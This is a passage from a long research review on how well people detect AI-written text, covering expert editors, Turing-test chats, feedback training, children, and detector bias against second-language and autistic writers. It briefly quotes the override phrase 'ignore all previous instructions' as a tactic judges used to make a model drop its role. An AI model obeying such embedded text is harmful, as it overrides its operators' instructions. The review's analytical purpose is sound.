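| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 80% | 10% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, paraphrased | 95% | 87% | 4% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79% | 17% | 3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro, told to avoid the experts' cues | 74% | 0% | 7% | 0 of 60 |

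The experts' majority vote was wrong about only one of the 300 articles, but individually they were right 91% of the time on average. If five such readers made their mistakes independently, their majority vote would be wrong on about two of 300 articles. A teacher or editor reading alone has no other readers to outvote their mistakes.

The experts had to pass two tests to join the panel, although the paper's title also implies that anyone who often writes with ChatGPT has this skill. Russell and colleagues recruited ten freelancers who had edited AI text, used language models frequently and worked as editors or writers. Each first judged five articles that at most two of the original five annotators had got right, and needed four correct answers to continue. Five passed and went on to judge the rest of the first set, where four reached the required 90%. Six of the ten therefore didn't qualify,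 despite having the right background.

The background seems to matter, since ten people guessing would produce five or more passes only about 3% of the time. The selection guaranteed high scores on the first set, but it cannot explain the results on the other four, which contained new articles.

The four less accurate annotators included a writer, a copywriter who also tutored English, and someone in finance who used several chatbots daily. So neither writing for a living nor using chatbots every day was enough to make someone a good judge. Editing AI text may usefully combine the two, because an editor knows a model wrote the text and looks closely for its faults. With so few annotators, this is only a plausible guess.

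### What the experts noticed

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, citing words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament". They mentioned sentence structure in 36%, including lists of exactly three items and the pattern "not only … but also". About a quarter of explanations concerned grammar and punctuation, which were usually flawless in AI text, and nearly as many concerned a lack of originality. The experts also noticed that everyone quoted in an AI article tended to speak in the same polished voice as the article.

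Each expert relied on a different mix of these clues. Only one noticed the names, even though 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's contained an Emily or a Sarah. Another paid more attention to whether the details served a purpose. The expert who relied most on vocabulary had never used Claude, and caught 80% of Claude's articles while wrongly flagging 30% of the human ones in the same test. But three others who had never used Claude each caught at least 97% of its articles, so most of what they had learned from ChatGPT applied to another company's model.

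Paraphrasing GPT-4o's articles sentence by sentence didn't help them pass as human-written. The experts mentioned AI vocabulary more often when judging the paraphrased versions than when judging the originals.

The last set was a harder test. Russell and colleagues paid the experts to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and gave it to o1-pro, a reasoning model from OpenAI, along with examples of human and AI articles. They told the model to avoid everything the guidebook associated with AI. Four of the experts still caught between 87% and 100% of these articles, almost as many as when o1-pro wrote without the guidebook. They were less confident, and one of them wrongly flagged 23% of the human articles, up from 7%. Some of the old clues remained and new ones appeared, such as a habit of putting "Dr." or "Prof." before people's names.

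The remaining expert caught none of the 30. This reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used plenty of both. The same expert had already done badly in the previous set, catching only 17% of o1-pro's ordinary articles after catching at least 87% of those by GPT-4o and Claude. An expert who reliably detects older models can evidently fail when a new one comes out, and this one received no feedback that might have revealed the problem.

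### Experience in live chat

Live chats provide weaker evidence that experience helps. In their 2023 public test, Jones and Bergen found that judges who knew more about language models were more accurate. Age, gender, education and how often people used chatbots made no significant difference.

Judges also got better at both catching machines and recognising people as they played more games. A GPT-4 player called November passed in 43% of games with first-time judges and about 28% with returning ones, while human partners' pass rate rose from 63% to about 68%. That is an increase in d′ from roughly 0.5 to 1.0. Some of the increase may come from selection, since people who are good at a game are more likely to play it again.

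The three-party test did not confirm either result. Jones and Bergen compared judges' accuracy with their exit survey answers and found no factor that predicted accuracy in both of their groups, students and Prolific workers. Knowledge of language models and frequency of chatbot use had no significant effect in either group. The number of games played had an effect only among the Prolific workers. Students who thought they had done well generally had, but Prolific workers' estimates of their own accuracy did not predict how well they had done.

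These null results don't rule out a moderate difference between experienced and inexperienced judges, because each person judged only four games and luck had a large influence on individual scores. If judges' true accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and a correlation of 0.5 with experience, the correlation between experience and scores from four games would be only about 0.2, which a study of 126 students would fail to detect almost half the time. The test does rule out a difference as large as the one between Russell's experts and non-experts, at least for the kinds of experience in the survey.

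### A thousand readers of news

For *Can Humans Tell?*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) collected 2,318 judgements of news fragments from 1,054 people. They used one slider from 0 to 100 to rate whether a machine or a human was more likely to have written each fragment, and another to rate whether the news was fake. Six models, ranging from GPT-4o to small open models, wrote the AI fragments with persona prompts.

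Participants' ratings of human and AI fragments did not differ significantly, and no model was easier to recognise than the others. But participants who said they were more familiar with fake news, a measure the researchers call domain expertise, tended to judge the source more accurately (a correlation of 0.35).

Average accuracy can be near chance even if some people are very good at telling AI text from human text. If one reader in 20 was right 95% of the time and everyone else guessed, average accuracy would be about 52%, and researchers could easily conclude that people can't tell. A few skilled readers are a less likely explanation for a correlation across the whole sample. If familiarity with fake news improves people's ability to separate the two sources, and participants on average did no better than chance, then the least familiar participants must have done worse than chance. This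 can happen, as it did with poetry, but there is a simpler explanation.

Machines wrote about 98% of the fragments, so participants could score well by being suspicious of everything, and people who know a lot about fake news may well be more suspicious. Loth and colleagues found two groups of participants, "Skeptics" who distrusted most fragments and "Believers" who trusted most of them. The correlation may therefore reflect only response bias, not a difference in the ability to tell machine text from human text.

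The lack of human text also weakens the main result. If the judgements followed the same split as the fragments, only about 46 concerned human writing, too few to rule out a small difference between the ratings of up to a third of a standard deviation. The reported counts are also inconsistent. According to the paper, each participant judged at least five fragments and the median was 12, but 2,318 judgements from 1,054 people is an average of 2.2. The correlation depends on individual participants' scores, so it deserves little weight until the researchers explain the discrepancy.

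### Knowing the subject

Doctors' and teachers' expert knowledge of what a good abstract or essay contains rarely seems to help them recognise AI text. In *Confidence without consensus?*, urologists judged human and AI abstracts of the same studies and were right 49.3% of the time. The paper compares this with earlier results from other clinicians, which range from 44.7% in a nearly identical study of ear, nose and throat specialists to 68% for reviewers of biomedical abstracts.

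One of those earlier studies, by Silva and colleagues, used essays written for a contest in the journal *Stroke*. Members of the editorial board were right exactly half the time. But *Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle* notes that members with experience of language models did better, which suggests that knowing how models write helps more than knowing the subject.

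Subject knowledge should help most when the model makes a mistake that only a specialist would notice. In a possible example from Ramos, five medical readers judged reports on lower-spine scans and were right 78% of the time. The non-specialists had more trouble than the others, but five readers are too few to be confident about the difference.

*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* summarises a study in which Fleckenstein and colleagues tested whether novice and experienced teachers could tell AI essays from essays by learners of English. The novices generally couldn't. The experienced teachers did slightly better with good essays but failed with weak ones, perhaps because they didn't expect a model to write badly. Both groups were overconfident.

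In another study in Ramos's review, Alkhofi found that 20 university instructors of English as a second language had a 28% chance of correctly identifying a machine translation into Arabic. This appears to be a hit rate, so it may not mean that they did worse than chance. Anyone who usually answered "human" would have a low hit rate. Without the false-alarm rate for human translations, we can't tell whether the instructors could distinguish the two.

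Knowing a place might help people judge news about it. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025) gave 20 articles about South Africa to 56 South Africans and 33 people from other countries. Ten articles were real, and ten were versions with false claims inserted by GPT-4o. Participants rated each article from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true), so they were judging whether the news was true, not who had written it.

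Schlippe and colleagues conclude that the South Africans were better at recognising true news and worse at recognising fake news. The average ratings, which can be worked out from the paper's error scores, point to a different conclusion:

| Participants | Average rating of true articles | Average rating of fake articles |
|---|---|---|
| South Africans | 3.41 | 3.49 |
| Others | 2.92 | 3.19 |

Both groups found the fake articles slightly more believable than the true ones. The South Africans gave higher ratings to everything, which made them seem accurate on the true articles and inaccurate on the fake ones. Their local knowledge may have reduced the error a little, but it didn't let them distinguish true articles from fake ones.

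Students did better than Prolific workers in live chat. Shared background may be more useful there than in reading a text, because judges can use it to choose their questions and don't have to rely on the text happening to mention something they know about.

### Can people learn?

In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Clark and colleagues tested whether people could tell AI-written stories, news articles and recipes from human ones. Participants were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 and 50% with the newer GPT-3. The researchers then gave separate groups one of three kinds of brief training: instructions on which features to look for, examples with explanations, or comparisons of a human text with an AI one. Only the examples significantly improved accuracy, and according to Schlippe it still rose to just 55%.

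Practice with more recent models has produced slightly better results. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024) mentions a 2023 study in which teachers of English as a second language identified AI essays with 61% accuracy, which rose to 67% after brief exposure to such texts and some self-training.

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) ran the most careful test of training in *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits*, the published version of the Czech preprint that summarises Fleckenstein's work. They gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of human texts in many genres from a Czech collection and told it to continue each in the same style. They then paired about 100 words of each continuation with about 100 words from the rest of the original. They removed formatting characters so participants couldn't rely on asterisks, which gave away many texts in Wang's study.

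The 254 participants were native Czech speakers, mostly university students or graduates, with an average age of 24. Each saw 17 pairs of texts and tried to pick the human text in each pair. Some participants, chosen at random, learned after every pair which text was which, while the others received their results only at the end. Neither group received advice about what to look for.

| Group | Accuracy | 95% interval | d′ |
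|---|---|---|---|
| Results only at the end | 55.4% | 52.0–58.7% | 0.2 |
| Feedback after each pair | 65.1% | 62.4–67.8% | 0.55 |

The 65.1% includes the first few pairs, when participants had learned very little. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimate that accuracy in the feedback group rose from about 55% at the start to above 70% by the end, while the other group did not improve. That is a large gain for a short exercise, although the estimates for individual pairs fluctuate a lot.

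Feedback also changed how confidence related to accuracy. The two groups were about equally confident on average, but participants without feedback were less accurate the more confident they felt. When they gave the highest confidence rating, they were wrong more than half the time. Several were wrong so consistently that they must have been following a mistaken rule. With feedback, the most confident answers were usually right. The relationship between confidence and accuracy in this group was not quite statistically significant, so the better-supported finding is that feedback stopped participants from being more confident when they were wrong.

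Participants tended to assume that the more readable text was human, even though they found the AI text easier to read in about 70% of pairs. Feedback weakened this assumption but didn't eliminate it.

In the Czech survey, how often participants used language models did not predict their accuracy in either group. This seems to contradict Russell's results, but Russell's experts edited or wrote with AI, passed a screening test, and had around seven times as much text to judge. The Czech survey measured only how often people used a language model, so someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes every day would count as a frequent user, even if they never think about its prose.

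Milička and colleagues trained and tested people on one model with one prompt, and didn't test them again later. Participants may have learned how GPT-4o continues a Czech text, which might not help much with another model. In an earlier study by Jakesch and colleagues, people judging online profiles didn't improve even when they were given feedback.

### Children, older adults and second-language readers

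Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children’s susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested 37 American children aged 6 to 10. The children heard about a teacher called Ms. Shelby and a "SmartBot", watched the bot produce a story and a picture, and decided which of the two had made each of 128 items. The 32 texts were passages of 30–35 words about subjects such as animals and space, half taken from children's books and half written by ChatGPT. A computer voice read them aloud so that reading ability wouldn't matter.

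The children judged 47% of the texts correctly, which is close to chance. Across texts and images together, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 59% for adults under 35. Among the children, age, vocabulary and abstract reasoning made no difference.

Children who used more technology at home did worse (r = −0.52). Langer and colleagues suggest that exposure to AI content may make it seem normal. But their survey counted televisions, tablets and voice assistants, and every parent said their child had not used generative AI, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of experience with language models. The study also had only 37 children, so the true correlation could be much weaker.

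There is less evidence about older adults. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* cites a study of people aged 13 to 23 who generally couldn't recognise AI text, although the older and college-educated participants did better. Age made no significant difference in the live tests or the Czech experiment. These samples were mostly young or middle-aged, so the results can't be extended to people in their seventies. One study in Ramos's review found that older people were less accurate with images.

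These studies include almost no second-language readers. Russell's experts, the Czech participants and Wang's annotators were all native speakers. Wang and colleagues think strong language skills help readers notice when a text is too formal or repetitive. This is plausible, but a study of only native speakers can't test it.

### Does experience survive a disguise?

Experienced judges may be good at recognising AI text because they have learned models' default style. If so, their advantage over other judges should shrink when a persona prompt or fine-tuning removes that style. To test this, researchers would need experienced and inexperienced judges to read AI text with and without the default style.

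The closest evidence comes from Fleckenstein's teachers. As predicted, experience gave them a slight advantage with good essays, which resemble a model's normal output, and none with weak ones, where the model was in effect imitating a poor student. But their experience was mainly with student writing, and such a slight advantage could easily disappear by chance.

A similar pattern appeared when AI models and human writers competed to imitate novelists. When the AI was only prompted, general readers chose its passage as closer to the author's style 22 percentage points more often than expert writers did. After fine-tuning, the gap was 6 points. The experts' resistance to AI prose largely disappeared along with the chatbot style. However, their expertise was in writing, and they were asked to choose the better imitation rather than identify the AI passage.

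Russell's results fit the explanation less well. Four of the experts kept nearly all their accuracy when o1-pro was given a list of their own clues, so either they had learned something deeper than the list or the model couldn't follow it completely. The habits that remained in its articles suggest that the model couldn't follow the list completely. The expert who failed completely had relied on formality, a default trait that a prompt can change. The non-experts read only the first set, so we can't tell how much the gap between the groups changed.

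Outside experiments, people often don't try to hide their use of AI. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), two raters looked for AI-written answers in an online survey. Their verdicts agreed fairly well with the researchers' other checks, although the raters accepted 11 participants those checks had flagged and suspected six the checks had passed. The researchers think the raters succeeded mainly because participants weren't trying to hide their AI use, and they expect this success to be temporary.

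Jones and Bergen's published data could provide another test. In their five-minute three-party tests, every judge faced both GPT-4.5 and Llama with the persona, and one of the two without it. Anyone could check whether judges who knew more about language models did better against the model without the persona but not against the two with it. Each judge played only one game against a model without the persona, so only a large effect would show up.

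A more decisive experiment would show people like Russell's experts text from fine-tuned models. Pangram, the detector that matched the experts' majority vote on ordinary AI articles, flagged only 3% of the passages by models fine-tuned on a novelist's work. If experts fail on the same passages, their skill depends on AI models' default style. If they succeed, they must be noticing something that fine-tuning leaves in the text and Pangram doesn't detect. Researchers would also need to repeat the test with current models, since Russell's experts had learned their clues from models released in 2024 or earlier.

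## What judges expect a human to sound like, and the people who do not fit

Russell's experts knew how the models of 2024 wrote, but a judge also needs to know how people write. Judges compare a text with their ideas of both, and either idea can be wrong or out of date. Someone who still thinks of chatbots as clumsy will take a polished paragraph for human work, while a judge who expects human writing to make sense may decide that a machine wrote a difficult poem.

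Judges can have zero or negative sensitivity even when human and AI texts differ. If they rely on features that are equally common in both, they will score near chance, and if they take a typically human feature for a sign of AI, they will do worse than chance. People also get mistaken for AI when they don't write the way a judge expects people to write.

### Profiles for guests, dates and clients

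The most thorough study of these ideas used models from before ChatGPT. For *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) collected profiles that people had written for Airbnb, the dating site OkCupid and the freelance marketplace Guru. They fine-tuned GPT-2 or GPT-3 on the profiles from each site to write new ones. In the three main experiments, 4,000 Americans each read 12 or 16 profiles, half of them written by a model, and rated how likely each was to be AI-generated.

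Accuracy was between 50% and 52% on all three sites, and neither a $3 bonus for good scores nor feedback after each answer improved it. But the readers agreed with one another slightly more often than chance would produce (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement), so they must have relied on some of the same cues.

To identify these cues, the researchers measured about 180 features of the profiles and paid 1,300 other people to mark which profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then compared the features that made readers suspect AI with those that were more common in AI profiles.

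| Feature of the profile | Change in the odds that readers suspected AI | Change in the odds that AI wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitive | +8% | +47% |
| Nonsensical | +11% | +23% |
| Conversational words | −5% | −10% |
| Grammatical problems | +5% | −15% |
| Long words | +3% | −22% |
| Unusual word pairs | +4% | −33% |

Readers were right about the first three features and wrong about the other three. They also took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but neither reliably indicated who had written the text. People could see useful differences when asked about them directly, but gave them too little weight when judging who the writer was. A simple rule that called a profile AI if at least one in three raters had marked it as nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the readers.

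Jakesch and colleagues then tested whether software could exploit these habits. They trained it to predict readers' judgments, generated many new profiles, and sampled from the fifth that it rated most likely to seem human. New readers judged 65.7% of these to be human, compared with 51.7% of real people's profiles, a d′ of about −0.36. The software only selected from the language models' profiles and did not improve the models themselves.

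The paper calls the selected profiles "more human than human" after comparing the most promising fifth of the AI profiles with a random sample of human ones. This comparison is a little unfair, because the same filter would probably have raised the human score too. In practice, though, most people write one profile, while someone running fake accounts can generate hundreds and keep the best.

The belief that bad grammar is a sign of AI may have come from experience with older machines. By 2025 it clearly made AI text harder to detect. *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* reports that, in its Czech experiment, participants without feedback did better if they agreed beforehand that AI writes grammatically. Among participants who received feedback, this belief made no significant difference, perhaps because the feedback corrected those who had it wrong. It was the only one of several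 beliefs tested that mattered without feedback, but chance is an unlikely explanation (p < 0.001).

### Too rude for an AI

Judges in live chats give reasons that conflict even more. In the 2023 public test, they called partners AI for being too formal or too informal, too wordy or too brief, and for grammar that was too good or unconvincingly bad. Jones and Bergen take this to mean that no single style will convince everyone. Judges often cited an informal tone when they called a model human, but rarely when they called a real person human. Real people were more likely to get credit for a plausible life story. A few judges recognised people as human because those people were pretending to be bots.

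In their 2025 three-party test, Jones and Bergen found that some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it didn't behave like a modern assistant. One judge wrote, "I don't think AI would be so rude", and another mentioned sarcasm. Their idea of AI was accurate for ChatGPT but not for ELIZA. In another game, a judge chose ELIZA over a real person and commented, "I hope a real human wouldn't be this hostile", apparently taking the person's rudeness as a sign of a machine.

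Assumptions about what people know have also misled judges. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes an early contest in which one judge reasoned that no human would know so much about Shakespeare. Judges in the three-party test did well by taking ignorance as a sign of a human, but this rule counts against anyone who knows a lot.

The most effective strategies also changed. Asking about human experiences was among those most often linked to a correct verdict in 2023, but was one of the least effective in 2025. The most accurate judges in 2025 said something strange to see how the partner would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions", which can make a model drop its role. Few judges tried these tactics, which may work because the judge only needs a good idea of how people react to nonsense, not of how they normally chat.

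### Signs that depend on the setting

Outside experiments, people's ideas of AI writing differ between communities. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 74 surveys from high school and university students in Vermont and 11,882 warning labels that Wikipedia editors had put on pages they believed contained AI text. About half of the labels included a reason.

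Over 90% of the students were confident that they could at least sometimes recognise AI writing, but they disagreed about how. Some looked for flowery language and long sentences, others for plain words and short ones. One student thought AI used extremely formal grammar and also made many grammatical errors. The students agreed most that AI is neutral and has no opinions or feelings. Wikipedia editors, by contrast, suspected AI because the text was promotional or too enthusiastic.

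Morgenstern and colleagues attribute this to what each group considers appropriate. A friend who won't take sides seems insincere, and a gushing encyclopedia article breaks the rules. The writing is out of place in both cases, which is why so many descriptions include words like "too" and "overly". The researchers didn't check whether any of the texts came from a model. Both groups may be right, since a chatbot could easily be noncommittal about a friend's dilemma and gushing about a small-town museum. But if people suspect whatever seems out of place, they will also suspect humans who are new to a community and haven't learned its style.

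Communities can also settle on a shared idea of AI writing. Wikipedia's editors maintain a list of signs, and Morgenstern and colleagues measured how it affects the reasons editors give for labelling text as AI-written. They used Heaps' law, V = KN^β, where V is the number of different words in a text, N is its length and K is a constant. A lower β means that new words appear more slowly. β was 0.44 for reasons that cited the list and 0.60 for the others, so the reasons that cited it were more repetitive. Between December 2025 and September 2026, the share of reasons that named any feature of the text fell from about 80% to under 20%, as more editors just linked to the list or to a noticeboard. Three editors placed about 70% of all the labels, but the trend remained when the researchers left them out. A shared list can teach newcomers quickly, but if it is wrong or out of date, everyone who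 uses it will make the same mistakes.

The subject of a text can raise suspicion too. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* examines 863 critical Amazon reviews of bestsellers. Reviewers suspected AI authorship in 35% of the reviews of books about generative AI, and in no more than 6% of those in any other category. Reading about AI may make people more likely to suspect it. But that category also had the most self-published titles and may contain more AI text. The 35% also comes from only 37 reviews.

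### Judges who only read the transcript

Most people who come across a bot online are reading its exchange with somebody else, so they can't question it themselves. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024) tested how well people can judge from transcripts alone. They used 500 transcripts from the 2023 public test, half with a human partner and half with a machine, and gave 109 students 50 transcripts each.

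The students were right 48.6% of the time, while the original judges had judged 64.8% of the same chats correctly. The students called the best GPT-4 player human 78% of the time and called real people human 58% of the time, a d′ of about −0.6. The original judges had called that player human in about half of these chats. The students still recognised ELIZA as a machine 85% of the time, so they were paying attention.

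Some of the difference may come from the judges, since the original judges were volunteers from social media. But the students did about as well as the original judges at identifying people and ELIZA, and much worse only with the language models, which suggests that being unable to ask questions made the models harder to detect. The students also got slightly better with practice, even without feedback. Many said they first looked for formality and good grammar, then switched to looking for forced slang, so they had apparently revised their idea of AI just from reading the transcripts.

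Rathi and colleagues also gave the transcripts to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were right 31% and 36% of the time. As a judge, GPT-4 labelled the best GPT-4 player human in 71% of its chats, but labelled real people human in only 35% of theirs. This gives a d′ of about −0.94, a slightly stronger reversal than GPT-4.5 produced in human judges. The two models agreed on 69% of the transcripts, so they seem to have applied similar criteria for human conversation, which a prompted GPT-4 met better than people did.

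When GPT-4 judged 50 transcripts in a row with its earlier verdicts in view, its accuracy rose to 58%. The student readers' overall accuracy was 48.6%. The 58.2% given in the paper as the human match for GPT-4's result is only how often the students recognised real people. With only 50 transcripts, GPT-4's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 44% to 71%. A statistical measure of how predictable the messages were reached 69%, though the researchers had chosen its cut-off using the same transcripts. Newer models may be better judges than these two.

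### How often real people fail

Judges regularly mistake real people for machines.

| Setting | Real people judged human |
|---|---|
| "Human or Not", two-minute chats | 73% |
| *IMPersona*, chats with someone the judge knew | 71% |
| Controlled two-party test, 2024 | 67% |
| Public test, 2023 | 66% |
| Transcripts of the 2023 test, read by students | 58% |
| Online profiles | 52% |

In live chats, judges mistake people for AI between a quarter and a third of the time. This rate also depends on response bias, and judges in the 2023 test leaned towards answering "AI", so it doesn't mean that a third of people write like machines. The share of human-written profiles judged to be human is low partly because Jakesch and colleagues counted "not sure" as suspicion.

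Jones and Bergen expected people to be mistaken for machines more often as models improved, because a fluent, sensible answer would no longer prove that someone was human. The live tests show no such trend so far, but their designs differ too much to rule it out.

### Who human readers suspect

These averages don't show which people get misjudged. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman, 2024) looked for differences between groups by showing Americans press releases attributed to invented freelancers. People had written all of the texts, so every verdict of "AI" was a mistake. The freelancers differed only in name and photo. The researchers also made half of the texts sound more like AI by adding wordy sentences and rare synonyms.

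| Freelancer presented as | Readers who thought the text was AI-generated |
|---|---|
| Man / woman | 42% / 35% |
| White / Black | 40% / 37% |
| East Asian / White American | 42% / 35% |

Readers suspected men significantly more often than women when the text was in the inflated style, but almost equally often when it was in the plain style. The racial difference could easily be chance. The difference for East Asian names was significant in a simple analysis, but not after the researchers accounted for writing style. Because each group had only two names, even the gender result may partly reflect how readers felt about particular names, such as Brett or Meredith.

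On a scale of 0 to 100, readers' willingness to hire was around 75 when they were sure a person had written the text and around 40 when they were sure it was AI. Part of this gap may be because readers suspected AI when they already disliked the writing.

Kadoma and colleagues used the same texts for every group, so they tested prejudice about names and faces, not whether the prose of second-language writers attracts suspicion. It might, since readers in Jakesch's study took grammatical problems as a sign of AI, but the effect was small and today's readers may see errors as human.

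For autistic writers, the evidence about human judges is anecdotal. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, mention a professor whose correspondents accused them of using AI to write emails, and a student who thought her "formulaic" style had led to a false accusation. They also cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said that someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The rate was twice as high among Black teenagers as among white and Latino teenagers. This difference seems to conflict with the press release experiment, but teachers know their students, and some accusations may have started with detection software.

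Formal and skilled writers also risk being mistaken for AI. One Vermont student said people become sceptical when writing is "too good". *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* reports that even Russell's experts, who rarely mistook human writing for AI, could err when they focused on sentence structure. Careful human writers, like AI, use parallel phrases and lists of three.

### Who software suspects

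The best-known evidence of bias against second-language writers is about detection software. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes how Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI. Eighteen essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and 89 were flagged by at least one. But the detectors were almost always right about essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds.

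The detectors relied heavily on perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text's words are to a language model. Models tend to choose predictable words, and so do people with a limited vocabulary. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, even though the essays now contained AI text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that simplifying the American essays raised their false-positive rate.

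*Style as a Confound* (2026) objects that most studies compare different groups of writers, whose topics and personal habits may also differ. That is a fair criticism of the comparison between TOEFL candidates and American pupils, but the rewriting experiments largely avoid the problem because they changed the wording of the same essays. A more serious limitation is that the detectors date from 2023. The detection company Turnitin later reported that its tool was significantly biased against second-language writers only on texts under 300 words.

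The bias against autistic writers seems much smaller. Chambers and Kelley ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. These differences are statistically significant, but amount to four or five posts in a thousand. The forum is only a rough guide to whether the writer is autistic, and a newer detector might behave differently.

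We can't use results for detection software to predict how people will judge a text. Readers in Jakesch's study took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, while detectors based on perplexity treat unusual wording as a sign of human writing. If a second-language writer uses simple vocabulary, readers might therefore think the text is human while the software flags it as AI. If the writer uses a thesaurus, readers might suspect AI while the software classifies the text as human.

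### Writers who expect a check

People who fear being accused of using AI may change how they write. Tabach (2026), in *Can Humans Detect AI?*, had 21 people write short opinion pieces about remote work with a chatbot available. He warned 12 of them that an AI detection tool would analyse the result. Then 251 judges read pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". They picked the warned writer's text in 54% of 1,999 comparisons.

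The judges didn't know that both writers had access to the same chatbot, so their judgments don't show how well people can tell human text from AI text. Most writers in both groups pasted in the chatbot's words almost unchanged, and the two sets of texts had similar sentence lengths, vocabulary and use of pronouns. Tabach concludes that the judges noticed something these measures didn't capture.

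Part of the effect can be explained more simply by one warned writer who never used the chatbot. Judges picked that person's two texts as human 72% and 76% of the time. Without those two texts, the overall figure falls to about 52%, which by a rough calculation would no longer be significant by Tabach's test (p of about 0.07). The test also treats the 1,999 choices as independent, although they concern just 41 texts. The warning may have led a few people to write their own texts, which judges noticed, but there is little evidence that it taught anyone to disguise AI text.

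### Are people starting to write like models?

All these comparisons would change if people began to write more like AI, and there is good evidence that AI vocabulary has spread. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) summarises an analysis of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. It found that use of words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release. The analysis attributed the rise to ChatGPT after estimating how usage would have developed without it.

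*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) also finds that most AI-associated words became more common in unscripted speech after 2022, but the increase was moderate and much less sharp than in writing. Some of these words were already becoming popular, so models may have amplified a trend that people started. Unscripted speech is useful evidence because speakers can't paste in a chatbot's answer, though some academic speakers may have had help with their slides or notes.

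It is harder to tell in writing whether people have changed their style or are using a model. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites an estimate that authors used a language model to process at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research. Another estimate is that models substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for AI conferences.

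Studies that collect their human texts after 2022 may include some AI text by mistake, which would make readers seem worse at telling the two apart. Suppose readers flag 80% of AI abstracts and 20% of human ones, a d′ of about 1.7. If 13.5% of the supposedly human abstracts were really AI text, and readers flagged those at the same 80% rate, they would appear to flag 28% of human abstracts. Then d′ would fall to about 1.4, even though neither the readers nor the model had changed. Light editing by a model would have a smaller effect.

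A few words picked up from AI probably don't make a person seem like a machine in conversation, where judges also pay attention to tone, length and backstory. Some people may instead be avoiding dashes or words that readers now associate with AI, but none of the evidence above measures how common that is. Researchers can keep AI text out of their human samples by using writing from before ChatGPT, but they then compare today's models with people who had no reason to worry about sounding like AI.

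## When nobody has been told to look for AI

The judges in nearly all of these experiments knew that a machine had produced some of the texts or chats, and had to identify which. Someone who opens an email or marks an exam has other things to think about. They may fail to notice AI text because they wonder who wrote it and guess wrong, or because they never consider the question.

Laboratory tests measure only the first kind of failure, so they overstate how much AI text people notice in daily life. In "Human or Not", players flagged 60% of bots and 27% of people. Suppose equally skilled users of an ordinary website met the same partners, but only one user in ten considered whether the partner might be a bot. As a group, the users would flag 6% of the bots and 2.7% of the people. The d′ calculated from these rates would be about 0.37 instead of 0.87, even though the users who did wonder were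 as good as the players. So a low detection rate outside the laboratory doesn't prove that people would fail if asked to look.

### Messages from friends, job applicants and dates

Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, measured suspicion of AI use without asking about it. They had 647 American adults each read one email: a friend's thank-you note, a nanny's job application, a data analyst's cover letter or a colleague's feedback on a project. One group was told that the sender had written the message without AI, and another that the sender had used a chatbot to write all of it. A third group was told that either was possible. The fourth was told nothing about how the message was written, as in ordinary life. Everyone then rated the sender on ten traits, such as sincerity and trustworthiness.

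The ratings can reveal suspicion because people think less of a sender who they know has used AI. Zhu and Molnar treat an uncertain reader's impression of the sender as a weighted average:

I = (1 − p) × I(human) + p × I(AI)

Here, p is the probability the reader assigns to AI authorship, and I(human) and I(AI) are the impressions the reader would form if certain that a human or an AI, respectively, wrote the message. A reader who never thinks of AI behaves as if p were zero, however common AI messages are.

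The fourth group behaved in this way, giving virtually the same ratings as readers who knew a person had written the message. Even the third group's ratings were much closer to the human group's than to the AI group's, so the formula gives a p below one half. Yet 46% of the participants had used AI to write messages in the previous two weeks.

In *People remain "blissfully ignorant" of AI use in everyday messages*, Dolan (2026) describes a second experiment, run seven months later with 654 people. The new messages included a post about an internship, texts apologising for a cancelled dinner, and a dating profile. The uninformed readers again showed no suspicion, and they assumed the sender had put in as much mental effort as a writer known to be human. Heavy users of AI were no more suspicious than anyone else. Some kinds of experience help people recognise AI text when they are looking for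 it, as Russell's experts showed, but ordinary use of AI evidently doesn't prompt them to look.

Neither experiment tested whether readers could have recognised the AI text. The messages were AI-generated, as Molnar explains in Katie Couric Media's *Most People Don't Realize When a Personal Message They Receive Was Written by AI*, and every group read the same ones, so there was no human text to compare them with. The scenarios were also imaginary, and a reader who is really deciding whether to hire the nanny may think harder about the application.

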